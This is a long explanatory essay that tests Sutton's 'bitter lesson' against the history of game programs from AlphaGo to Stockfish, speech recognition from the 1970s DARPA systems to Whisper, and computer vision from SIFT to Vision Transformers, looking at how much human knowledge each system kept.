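Programs took longer to master Go than the other games. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. The empty points next to a group of stones are its liberties, and a group with no liberties is captured. Go has no obvious equivalent of counting material in chess, so nobody managed to write a good formula for scoring positions.

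AlphaGo, which DeepMind presented in 2016, learned to score positions with plenty of human help. DeepMind first trained a network to predict strong human players' moves in about 30 million positions from their games, then improved it through self-play. The network's inputs included hand-made features, such as the number of liberties a move would leave. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that AlphaGo won 99.8 percent of its games against other programs and beat the European champion 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

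AlphaGo, the program that made the breakthrough in Go, began by learning from human games. Sutton's claim is therefore too strong for AlphaGo when he writes that earlier efforts to use human knowledge of Go "proved irrelevant, or worse" once search worked at scale. The claim better fits its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games.

For AlphaGo Zero (2017), DeepMind removed the human games and the hand-made features. The network instead received 17 grids of numbers showing each player's stones over the last eight positions and whose turn it is, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Wollowski's (2024) lecture summary of DeepMind's paper. The program kept the rules, convolution and tree search. It also kept the knowledge that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change what a Go position means, which gave it eight training examples for every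 position.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who concluded that reinforcement learning can produce much stronger programs than methods that depend on experts. The score alone doesn't establish this, because DeepMind had also switched to a newer type of network and merged two networks into one. Each change added around 600 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. A player with a 600-point lead is expected to win about 97 percent of games.

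DeepMind also ran a better-controlled test by training the same type of network on human games. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human professionals' moves, but the self-play version was the stronger player within 24 hours. So the human games helped at first but later held the network back, as Sutton's third observation predicts.

### How the self-play loop works

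AlphaZero, from late 2017, applied nearly the same procedure to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop with these steps:

1. The network starts with random weights. For any position it gives a probability p for each move and a value v, its estimate of the result, from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).
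2. To choose a move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position it hasn't examined before. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the value into its record of every move along the line.
3. The program counts how often the simulations tried each move. These counts, as proportions, form the search's own recommendation, π, and the program picks its move accordingly.
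4. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules give the result z: −1, 0 or +1.
5. Training adjusts the weights so that v moves closer to z and p moves closer to π, for positions sampled from many such games.
6. The program plays new games with the updated network.

In step 2, the program has to balance moves that look good against moves it has barely tried. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the rule for AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, which uses a similar search. Leaving out a term that hardly matters in a search this short, the program picks the move with the highest

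Q + 1.25 · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value so far (on a scale from 0 to 1), P is the probability the network gave it, n is the number of times the simulations have tried it, and N is the total for all moves in that position.

Suppose N is 100. Move A has had 60 tries, with an average of 0.55 and a P of 0.40, so its score is 0.55 + 0.08 = 0.63. Move B has had only 5 tries, with an average of 0.50 and a P of 0.20, so its score is 0.50 + 0.42 = 0.92. The next simulation tries B. If B keeps averaging 0.50, its bonus shrinks to about 0.13 once it has had 20 tries, and A has the higher score again.

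The loop can improve without human opinions about moves because the search usually chooses better moves than the network would on its own. Training the network to match the search gives the next search a better starting point. The final result of each game, which the rules determine, corrects the network's value estimates.

AlphaZero needs a great deal of computation. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate games and 64 more to train the networks. To learn chess, the program played 44 million games in nine hours. Smith's program, which learned values for five pieces, played 10,000 games.

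### What AlphaZero still received

Silver and colleagues list the domain knowledge that remained. The program had perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to work out the position after each move in its search and to recognise the end of a game. The network's structure matched the grid of the board. Silver and colleagues also used the typical number of legal moves to set how much randomness to add during training, and typical game lengths to decide when to call a game a draw.

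The rules also shaped the network's inputs and outputs. In chess, the input was a stack of 119 grids of 8 by 8. Each of the last eight positions had 12 grids for the pieces and 2 for repetitions, and the other 7 grids covered matters such as castling rights. Moves had a similar encoding, with separate grids for queen-like moves and knight moves. Any chess expertise in the move encoding made little difference. When DeepMind tried a plain list of all possible moves instead, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical.

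DeepMind dropped the use of symmetry, because chess isn't symmetrical. Pawns only move forward, and castling differs on the two sides of the king. It dropped the trick even for Go, where it is valid. AlphaZero still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40 at Go, although that opponent had eight times as many training examples from each position. (DeepMind later trained AlphaGo Zero for far longer, and AlphaZero did not play that version.)

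In chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a version of the open-source program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat the champion shogi program, Elmo, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. Chess programmers complained about the conditions, such as the fixed minute per move and Stockfish's small amount of memory. In a longer match under tournament conditions, which DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

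AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Deep Blue's victory, by contrast, is usually credited to searching more positions. AlphaZero's large network did far more arithmetic per position, and it had already played 44 million games in training, so its smaller search doesn't mean it used less computation. Most of that computation went into learning which positions were worth examining.

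### MuZero learns the rules it plans with

AlphaZero's search depended on a perfect simulator of the game, which people had to write. MuZero replaced it with a learned one. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe three parts, which the program trains together. The first turns the current board into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state. The third estimates move probabilities and a value from a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network did from the board. A hidden state doesn't have to resemble a chessboard, as long as it leads to good predictions.

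AlphaZero's search used the rules to find the position after a move, exclude illegal moves, and stop when the game was over. MuZero learned a substitute for each of these uses. Its search could consider illegal moves or continue past checkmate, but the network learned to give illegal moves very low probability and to keep predicting the same result after a game ended.

MuZero still received the list of legal moves for the actual position on the board, and programmed rules still ended each real game and determined the winner. The designers' knowledge of chess also shaped the input. AlphaZero's network received the last 8 positions, but MuZero's received the last 100, because chess has draw rules that depend on what happened many moves ago.

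MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. The same algorithm also learned to play 57 Atari games from the screen and beat the previous best learning system on 42 of them. Its median score was about 20 times that of a human tester.

| | Human games | Expert features | Board symmetry | Rules for planning | Convolution | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
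| Deep Blue | Yes, for openings | Yes | No | Given | No | Yes |
| TD-Gammon, first experiments | No | No | No | Given | No | No |
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Given | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | Yes | Given | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero | No | No | No | Given | Yes | Yes |
| MuZero | No | No | No | Mostly learned | Yes | Yes |

MuZero's results also qualify Sutton's claim that search keeps benefiting from more computation. In Go, the trained program played better with more time per move, up to 10 seconds, although it had trained with about a tenth of a second. In the Atari games, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate there. A longer search through an inaccurate model mostly explores things that wouldn't happen in the game, so the benefit of more search can depend on the model's accuracy.

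### Did DeepMind really remove human knowledge?

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero paper had the title *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, and described the program as starting "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this overstates what DeepMind took out. Gary Marcus, a psychologist then at New York University, describes the abilities of a person or machine as a function of four things:

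cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in representations, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a. AlphaGo Zero had some of all three. DeepMind's programmers built in the tree search, so the program didn't have to learn to consider moves and replies. They built in convolution, which suits Go because many patterns of stones mean the same thing anywhere on the board. They also supplied the rules, the shape of the board and its symmetries. Using symmetry was a human judgement, since the same team left it out for chess.

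Marcus then compares these programs with the system DeepMind built for Atari games in 2015, which had no rules, no tree search and no representation of the game beyond the pixels, the score and the joystick moves. He suspects that DeepMind tried that system on Go, failed and didn't report it, though he has no direct evidence. He reasons that if the Atari system can't play Go well, part of AlphaGo Zero's strength must come from the additional structure built into it.

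MuZero, which appeared the following year, is a good test of this argument. Marcus had written that DeepMind would be unlikely to do as well if it took out the remaining knowledge. He was wrong about the rules used in planning, since MuZero learned a substitute for them and played just as well. He had also predicted that a system for both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than either system had alone, and that prediction is defensible. MuZero has less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero (Marcus's k) but more built-in algorithms (his a), because it keeps AlphaZero's tree search and adds a way of learning a model to search in.

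His point about tree search has held up well. When DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero's network without any search, its rating fell from about 5,200 to about 3,100, below that of the version that had beaten Lee. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a related test on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, replacing MuZero's search-based training with a standard method that doesn't plan ahead and keeping network size and the amount of training the same. The program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

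Convolution was easier to replace, at least in chess. Marcus wrote that he would be "astonished" if a Go program did as well with similar training but without convolution or an equivalent. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that began by reproducing AlphaZero for chess, has since switched from convolutional networks to Transformers, which can relate any square directly to any other. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) reported in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that such a network clearly outperformed AlphaZero's with an eighth of the computation. They also found that performance depends heavily on how the network represents the relations between squares, so people were still building in an assumption about the board, though a weaker one than convolution makes.

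Marcus also pointed out that each trained program could play only one game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes the same limit in AlphaZero. Marcus considers this limit serious because people can pick up a new game from a short explanation, while DeepMind's programmers had to code the rules and board of every new game for AlphaZero.

Much of the disagreement is about what "knowledge" means. DeepMind's title is accurate if the word refers only to knowledge of how to play Go well, since nobody told AlphaGo Zero that corners are valuable or which openings to prefer. But the designers also used what people knew about building Go programs, and several of them had just built the best one in the world. Sutton counts tree search as a general method, so keeping it is consistent with his argument. Convolution and the rules of the game are closer to facts about the domain. Researchers have since been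 able to largely remove the built-in rules, and in chess also convolution, without weakening play.

### KataGo puts some knowledge back

A program that starts from nothing can be slow to learn what people learn early. Beginners at Go learn about ladders in their first few lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned about them only late in its training. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it, in a zigzag that may cross the whole board. The outcome can depend on a single stone far away, which is hard to account for in a network that builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods.

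*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes David Wu's program KataGo, which learns by self-play like AlphaZero. Its inputs, however, also include liberties and which groups a ladder would capture. Wu added Go-specific training targets too. AlphaZero's network learns only one number from the result of a game, whereas KataGo's also learns to predict the final score and who will own each of the 361 points. If a player loses narrowly because of one lost corner, the ownership target shows the network where the player fell behind.

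KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. ELF had used about 2,000 processors for roughly two weeks, so KataGo needed around a fiftieth of the computation. Only part of this saving came from knowledge of Go. In shorter test runs, Wu removed his main techniques one at a time. The Go-specific inputs and targets together made training about 2.6 times as efficient, and four techniques that would also work for other games made it about 3.6 times as efficient.

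Wu's additions to KataGo don't have the weakness that Sutton warns about. The network can learn to ignore a ladder input that doesn't help, and no rule forces it to play as a human would. Because training can override this knowledge, there is no obvious reason why it should limit how good the program can become. The same was true of Tesauro's features. Someone with fifty times as much computation could do without Wu's additions, but Wu didn't have that much.

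KataGo also exposed a weakness in self-play. Tesauro had warned in 1995 that in a game without dice, a program that only plays itself might explore a narrow range of positions. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, mainly by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. The attacking program was otherwise a weak player, and humans could learn the trick. KataGo's evaluation missed a danger that a competent amateur would see by counting liberties, even though liberties were among its inputs.

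### Stockfish keeps its specialised search

The version of Stockfish that lost to AlphaZero had a design directly descended from Deep Blue's. It scored positions with a weighted sum of hand-designed features, including piece values, pawn structure, trapped pieces and a bonus for having both bishops. Its alpha-beta search skipped any line that couldn't affect the choice of move. Programmers had added many chess-specific rules to the search, such as searching further ahead after a check and examining captures of valuable pieces first.

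Silver and colleagues gave a reason to expect alpha-beta search to work poorly with neural networks. A network sometimes misjudges a position badly. AlphaZero's search averages over many positions, so individual errors tend to cancel out, whereas alpha-beta looks for the single best line and can carry the largest error through to the final decision. They also noted that earlier alpha-beta programs with neural networks had been too slow to compete with those using hand-written formulas.

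In 2020 Stockfish's developers solved the speed problem with a type of network that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi. The network is small, and its inputs record where each piece stands in relation to a king. An ordinary move changes only a few of these inputs, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. This lets it evaluate millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, played the previous version and won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. The developers removed the hand-written formula completely in 2024.

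Stockfish's learned evaluation replaced one that experts had refined for years, which seems to fit the bitter lesson, but human knowledge still shaped the new one. The first networks learned to imitate scores that Stockfish had produced using its hand-written formula and a search. Later networks also learned from Leela's games, so Stockfish now benefits from self-play that another project generated. People also chose inputs that describe pieces relative to the king because they know that the king's position affects everything else in chess.

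The specialised search stayed. Volunteers keep proposing small changes to it, and a network of donated computers tests each one by playing thousands of games. The search is hand-crafted because people come up with the changes, but the developers keep a change only if the statistics from these games show that it helps.

This combination has done better than the purer one. Leela and Stockfish took turns winning the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019 and early 2020. After Stockfish adopted its neural network, it won season after season through 2025, usually with Leela as the runner-up. By then nearly all the other leading chess programs also combined alpha-beta search with a small network. The two programs don't compete with equal computation, because Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and Leela on graphics processors. Most games between them also end in draws unless the organisers choose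 unbalanced openings. Still, eight years after AlphaZero's victory, the strongest chess program had replaced its hand-written evaluation of positions with a learned one but kept a search designed by people for chess.

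## Did speech recognition and computer vision discard human knowledge?

Sutton counts speech and vision among his four examples, and he is right that researchers in both fields made progress by giving up detailed theories of how people hear and see. But they kept some broad assumptions about sounds and images, and came to rely on a very large number of human judgements. A game program can generate its own training data because the rules determine who has won, but no such rules determine which words somebody spoke or what a photograph shows, so people have to supply the answers.

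### The DARPA speech programme

In 1971 the US Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, started a five-year programme to build computers that understand spoken sentences. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, lists the programme's goals. A system had to accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an artificial grammar. It had to misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences and run in a few times real time on a fast computer.

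Sutton describes a speech recognition competition between two sides. One used special methods that relied on knowledge of words, the vocal tract and phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language, such as the p and b in "pat" and "bat"). The other used hidden Markov models, which were more statistical and needed much more computation. Sutton says the statistical side won. His account fairly describes the next twenty years, but not the programme in which the two sides competed.

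The most relevant systems all came from Carnegie Mellon University. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes how his group built several systems partly to learn from the faults of each. Hearsay-I (1972) had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, which proposed and rejected guesses about the sentence. For spoken chess moves, it used the position on the board to reject interpretations that made no sense. It got 7 percent of words wrong in chess, where its builders had trained it carefully, but 45 percent over a wider range of tasks.

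In Dragon (1974), the Markov-model system, graduate student James Baker replaced the separate modules with one network in which every path was an allowed pronunciation of an allowed sentence. Dragon searched all the paths in parallel for the one that best matched the recording. It got 51 percent of sentences wrong, compared with 69 percent for Hearsay-I, but ran five to ten times slower. This fits Sutton's account well, since a more general method did better by using more computation.

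Harpy (1976) fits less well. Its builder, Bruce Lowerre, studied which design choices had made the two earlier systems work. According to his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), he kept Dragon's single network but dropped the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Harpy also followed only the paths that scored close to the best one so far, a technique called beam search. Its network for the 1,011-word task had 15,000 nodes, and the search typically compared only about 3 percent of them with the sound.

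People wrote Harpy's grammar and its rules for how sounds change where two words meet, as when "did you" becomes "didja". Lowerre used semi-automatic methods to learn the pronunciations of words and the templates for individual sounds from recordings. So Harpy used some learning, but it was less statistical than Dragon and contained a lot of linguistic knowledge.

Hearsay-II, the last of the four, went back to cooperating modules. Erman and colleagues describe how it processed the spoken question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which a user might ask about a list of research papers. Once the program had recognised "are", the grammar allowed 292 possible next words, and the program eliminated 277 of them by comparing them with the recording.

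These were the results at the end of the programme. Two of the systems came from elsewhere: HWIM from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, and the other from the System Development Corporation (SDC).

| System | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 28 | 184 sentences, 5 speakers |
| Hearsay-II | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 85 | 22 sentences, 1 speaker |
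| HWIM | 56% | 500 | 124 sentences, 3 speakers |
| SDC | 76% | 92 | 54 sentences, 1 speaker |

Harpy was the only system that clearly met the target, and it used about a tenth of the computation the planners had allowed. HWIM and the SDC system had harder tasks, with many more words possible at each point, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the others. Harpy and Hearsay-II, though, were given the same test.

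Erman and colleagues offer three explanations for why Harpy beat Hearsay-II. Harpy was efficient enough to consider more possible sentences at once, so it was less likely to discard the right one early. It also had better rules about word boundaries, and its builders had spent longer debugging and tuning it. Sutton could cite the first explanation, but the second is an advantage in hand-crafted knowledge. Reddy called speech one of the few examples in AI where adding knowledge had made a system both faster and more accurate.

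Frederick Jelinek, who had led IBM's speech group, remembered the outcome differently. His group was invited to the programme's meetings but didn't compete. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, the text of a speech on receiving a lifetime award, Jelinek (2009) calls Dragon "clearly the best" of the programme's recognisers and Harpy the best of the rest. He may be right about which idea had the most promise, but the Carnegie Mellon figures don't support his judgement as a ranking of the finished systems. He also had a stake in the question, because IBM had hired James Baker and his wife Janet, another speech researcher, and had built its own recognisers on Markov models.

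### How a hidden Markov model works

A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of states that produce sounds. The states are "hidden" because the computer has only the sounds and must work out which states probably produced them.

Consider the names of the letters C ("see") and S ("ess"). Each has two states, an *s* and a vowel, but in opposite orders. Suppose the computer labels each short slice of a recording as either a hiss or a tone, and the recording consists of a hiss, another hiss and a tone. The model needs two sets of probabilities:

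- The *s* state produces a hiss 90 percent of the time and a tone 10 percent of the time. The vowel state produces a tone 80 percent of the time and a hiss 20 percent.
- After each slice, the speaker stays in the *s* state with probability 0.6 and leaves it with probability 0.4. For the vowel, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3.

The word "see" could have produced this recording in two ways. The speaker may have spent two slices on the *s* and one on the vowel, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.156. Or the speaker may have spent one on the *s* and two on the vowel, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.040. The total is 0.196. The same calculation for "ess" gives 0.004, so the recording is about 48 times more probable if the word was "see".

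The sound is only half of the evidence. Jelinek gives the full rule, which is to choose the words W that make

P(A | W) · P(W)

as large as possible, where A is the recording. The first factor comes from the acoustic model, as in the example. The second comes from a language model, which estimates how likely somebody is to say those words at all. If the letter before was U, and S follows U 100 times as often as C does, the recogniser should choose S despite the sound.

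In a real system, a training procedure adjusts the acoustic probabilities until they fit recordings of people reading known sentences, so nobody has to write down how an *s* differs from an *f*. The method is general in Sutton's sense because more recordings and more computation produce better estimates. But people still have to choose the states, and in the 1970s and 1980s they used phonetics to do it.

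### IBM and the linguists

Jelinek recalls that IBM feared computers might become fast enough for every existing need, after which nobody would buy better ones. Somebody suggested that speech recognition would use plenty of computing power, and IBM set up a group to work on it in 1972.

By about 1978 the group wanted to move from artificial sentences to real office correspondence, so it needed a language model for ordinary English. Stan Petrick, one of its linguists, had said he would "just make a little grammar", but he never did. The group instead counted how often each word followed each pair of words in a body of text. Many acceptable three-word sequences never occurred in the text, so the group combined these counts with the frequencies of word pairs and single words. The resulting recogniser, Tangora, could take dictation with a 5,000-word vocabulary by 1984 if the speaker paused between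 words and had trained it on their own voice.

This is the background to a famous joke in the field, that whenever Jelinek fired a linguist, his recogniser improved. Rogers uses it to introduce the bitter lesson in language processing, but the original wording is uncertain. According to Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek*, Jelinek remembered saying "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up" at a workshop in December 1988, though the published proceedings don't include it. Another researcher, Roger Moore, dated a version about firing "a phonetician/linguist" to a workshop in 1985. The version in the National Academy of Engineering's *Frederick Jelinek 1932-2010* (2011) adds that the payroll goes down.

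The joke is poor evidence about linguistics. According to Jelinek's own history, IBM had lent the group three linguists, who went back to their old department. His group also kept trying to use grammar. He writes that its members were dissatisfied with their word counts and "sure" that a grammatical approach would be better. In 1987 they paid the University of Lancaster to mark the grammatical structure of many English sentences by hand, so that a program could learn from them. The group wanted quantity more than perfect accuracy, and preferred intelligent native speakers to experts, expecting the mistakes to cancel out. It was still paying for human knowledge of grammar, in the form of thousands of examples rather than a linguist's rules.

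IBM's acoustic models also relied on phonetics. A pronunciation dictionary turned "table" into the sounds T, EI, B and L. Because neighbouring sounds affect each other, IBM modelled each sound in the context of the sounds before and after it. With about 50 sounds, a separate model for every combination would have required 50³ = 125,000 models, so a program grouped similar contexts.

### What speech recognisers dropped and what they kept

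The rest of this machinery lasted a long time. Carnegie Mellon itself adopted hidden Markov models in the 1980s with its Sphinx recogniser. In *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, a history of the field, Ney (2012) credited forty years of improvement to better statistical methods and still listed the usefulness of theories from phonetics and linguistics as controversial. When neural networks took over in about 2012, they at first replaced only the part that estimated how well a slice of sound matched a state, leaving the states, the dictionary and the separate language model in place.

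*Deep Speech* (Hannun and colleagues, 2014) describes a network that went from sound to letters and needed neither a phoneme dictionary nor the concept of a phoneme. It learned spelling and pronunciation together from thousands of hours of transcribed speech, although a separate language model still helped to choose between spellings. OpenAI's Whisper (2022) went further and learned to produce text directly from 680,000 hours of internet audio with matching transcripts. OpenAI's researchers wrote rules to filter out transcripts produced by other speech recognisers, because they wanted human ones.

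A piece of knowledge about hearing survived all of this. Whisper doesn't receive the raw sound wave. A fixed program first measures how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands (128 in a later version), a hundred times a second. The bands follow the mel scale, which researchers derived from experiments on how people perceive pitch. A common formula for it is

mel = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

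where f is the frequency in hertz. Going from 100 to 200 hertz adds 133 mels, while going from 5,000 to 5,100 hertz adds only 20. The bands are therefore narrow at low frequencies, where people hear small differences, and wide at high ones. The program then takes the logarithm of the energy, which roughly matches how people perceive loudness.

This step fails the override test, because training cannot recover detail that the step has averaged away. The loss seems to be small in practice, probably because people have shaped their languages around what human ears can distinguish. The step is useful because it reduces each second of a recording from 16,000 measurements to 100 time steps.

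A network can also learn its own version of the mel bands. *Learning the Speech Front-End with Raw Waveform CLDNNs* (Sainath et al., 2015), from Google, found that a recogniser given the raw wave matched one given mel bands once it had over 2,000 hours of training speech. This removed the assumption built into mel bands but did not improve the result. Current systems differ in which input they use. Among those from 2025, Mistral's Voxtral and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni take 128 mel bands, while Meta's Omnilingual ASR, which covers more than 1,600 languages, takes the raw wave.

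### From SIFT to learned filters

Sutton discusses vision much more briefly than speech recognition. He writes that early researchers looked for edges, for simple three-dimensional shapes called generalised cylinders, or for SIFT features, and that "today all this is discarded".

David Lowe of the University of British Columbia introduced SIFT (the scale-invariant feature transform) in 1999. It describes small patches of a picture so that a computer can recognise the same patch in another picture, even if the camera has moved or turned. It works as follows:

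1. Blur the picture by several different amounts and subtract each version from the next. Keep the spots that stand out most from their surroundings.
2. Find the main direction in which brightness changes around each spot, and rotate the patch so that this direction always points the same way.
3. Divide the patch into a grid of 4 by 4 squares. In each square, record how strongly the brightness changes in each of 8 directions. This gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers.
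4. Rescale the 128 numbers to a standard total size, cut any that exceed 0.2 down to 0.2, and rescale them again. This makes changes in lighting matter less.

Lowe chose every step himself, including the 0.2, which he found by experiment. To recognise cats, researchers collected many such descriptions from each photograph and trained a fairly simple classifier on them. The classifier could learn which descriptions suggested a cat, but it couldn't change how they were computed.

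Convolutional networks learn the features too. A convolution multiplies each pixel in a small patch by a weight and adds up the products. For example, a 3-by-3 filter might have weights of −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. If a patch has a brightness of 10 in its left and middle columns and 90 in its right column, the filter's output is 3 × (90 − 10) = 240. If the patch is evenly lit, the output is 0, so the filter detects vertical edges. Later layers apply more filters to these outputs.

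In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered such a network, later called AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its top five guesses left out the correct category for 15.3 percent of the pictures. The runner-up, which combined SIFT with other hand-designed features, missed 26.2 percent. Most vision researchers switched to learned features within a few years.

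After training, many of AlexNet's first filters detected edges and patches of colour. The early researchers had been right that edges matter, but they couldn't write down the millions of weights needed to recognise a cat from its edges. Some people also still use SIFT. COLMAP, a widely used program that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs, relies on it to match points between pictures.

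### Convolution as an assumption

Using the same filter everywhere amounts to assuming that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. If a cat moves ten pixels to the right, the filter's output moves the same distance, a property called equivariance. A network that has learned to detect whiskers in one corner therefore doesn't have to learn to detect them again in the others. The filter's small size builds in convolution's other assumption, that neighbouring pixels are related.

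Both assumptions suit ordinary photographs, because the photographer could usually have pointed the camera slightly to one side. They suit some other pictures less well. Facebook's DeepFace (2014) first aligned every face so that the eyes were always in the same place. Eyebrows and chins then had fixed positions too, so some later layers used different filters for different parts of the picture.

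Rodney Brooks counts convolution as human ingenuity, and the Vision Transformer is the best test of how much it matters. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google (2020) cut each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and fed them to a Transformer as a sequence, much like the words in a language model's input. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 squares. The network can combine information from any of the squares from the first layer onwards, and it has to learn which squares are neighbours.

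The design still contains a little knowledge about pictures. Each square keeps adjacent pixels together, and the first step applies the same operation to every square, so that step is a coarse kind of convolution. But the assumptions built into the network are much weaker than those in a convolutional network.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained Vision Transformers and convolutional networks on datasets of different sizes. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the Vision Transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. When trained on about 300 million pictures from a private Google collection, they were more accurate. The largest Vision Transformer reached 88.55 percent accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54 percent for the best comparable convolutional network, and needed about a quarter of the computation to train.

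This looks like a textbook case of the bitter lesson, but two later results make it less clear.

*Training Data-Efficient Image Transformers* (Touvron and colleagues, 2020) showed that the Vision Transformer didn't need 300 million pictures to be competitive. Trained on ImageNet alone, a medium-sized Vision Transformer had scored 77.9 percent. Nearly the same network reached 83.1 percent with a better training procedure, which included many more altered copies of each picture, and 85.2 percent when it was also taught to copy a convolutional network's answers. These training methods brought in assumptions about pictures similar to the one that had been removed from the network.

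The other result, at the largest scale, comes from *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), in which Samuel Smith and colleagues at DeepMind trained purely convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled pictures. The networks' error fell steadily as computation increased. The best reached 90.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as Vision Transformers trained with similar amounts of computation. So the earlier reversal probably owed a lot to the particular convolutional networks in the comparison and how Google had trained them.

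The 2023 result covers only one task, sorting photographs into categories. For that task, it is evidence that convolution's assumptions are close enough to the truth that they don't noticeably limit how low the error can go, at least at any scale anyone has tried. But the convolutional networks had no advantage at that scale either, so a designer with billions of pictures could leave those assumptions out and lose little accuracy.

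Vision Transformers have become the usual choice for large general systems anyway, partly because they make it easy to combine pictures with text in one model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, uses one to process images. But the assumption about neighbours has partly returned. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL (2025), most layers of the Vision Transformer compare each square only with others in the same small window, because comparing every square with every other takes a lot of computation for large pictures. Convolution also remains common on phones and other small devices. For DINOv3, a family of vision models released in 2025, Meta trained a Vision Transformer with 7 billion parameters and then used it to train smaller convolutional networks.

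### Where the human knowledge went

AlexNet's designers no longer had to specify what a cat looks like, but they relied on over a million photographs that other people had labeled. ImageNet's creators took their categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton had built by hand, and paid online workers to check whether each candidate photograph matched its category. The list of 1,000 categories includes about 120 dog breeds. A network trained on it learns to distinguish Norfolk terriers from Norwich terriers because people chose to give the two breeds separate labels.

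Labels draw on a different kind of knowledge from SIFT. Almost anyone can recognise a cat, but nobody can explain the process well enough to program it. *Understanding the World Through Action* (Levine, 2021) connects this to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who argued that rules people can state produce only a novice's performance, while experts rely on countless exceptions they can't articulate. On this view, hand-designed features were limited to what researchers could explain. Labels and transcripts also capture judgements people can't explain, and they can come from millions of people instead of a few specialists.

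People also add knowledge by altering the training pictures, which is called augmentation. AlexNet's designers trained it on random crops and mirror images of each photograph, and reported that without them they would have had to use a much smaller network. Whoever chooses an alteration is judging that it won't change the right answer, and that depends on the task. A mirrored cat is still a cat, but a mirrored "b" is a "d", so mirroring would harm a program that reads letters. Similarly, changing the colours is fine for a program that recognises chairs, but not for one that judges whether tomatoes are ripe.

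Labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to learn from pictures without them. Levine accepts the bitter lesson and regards human labelling as a bottleneck for the same reason as hand-made features. But Levine points out that a network trained without labels still needs an objective, a task to improve on, and that designing a useful one often takes considerable human insight into the domain. Levine's example is a popular method in which a network is trained to detect whether two altered pictures came from the same original.

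*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen et al., 2020) shows how much can depend on that insight. The researchers tested their network by training a simple classifier on the features it had learned. When they altered the pictures only by random cropping, the classifier got 33.1 percent of ImageNet pictures right. When they also distorted the colours, it got 56.3 percent. Two crops of the same photograph tend to have similar colours, so without the distortion a network can do the task by comparing colours and learn little about shapes, a shortcut the researchers had to notice and prevent.

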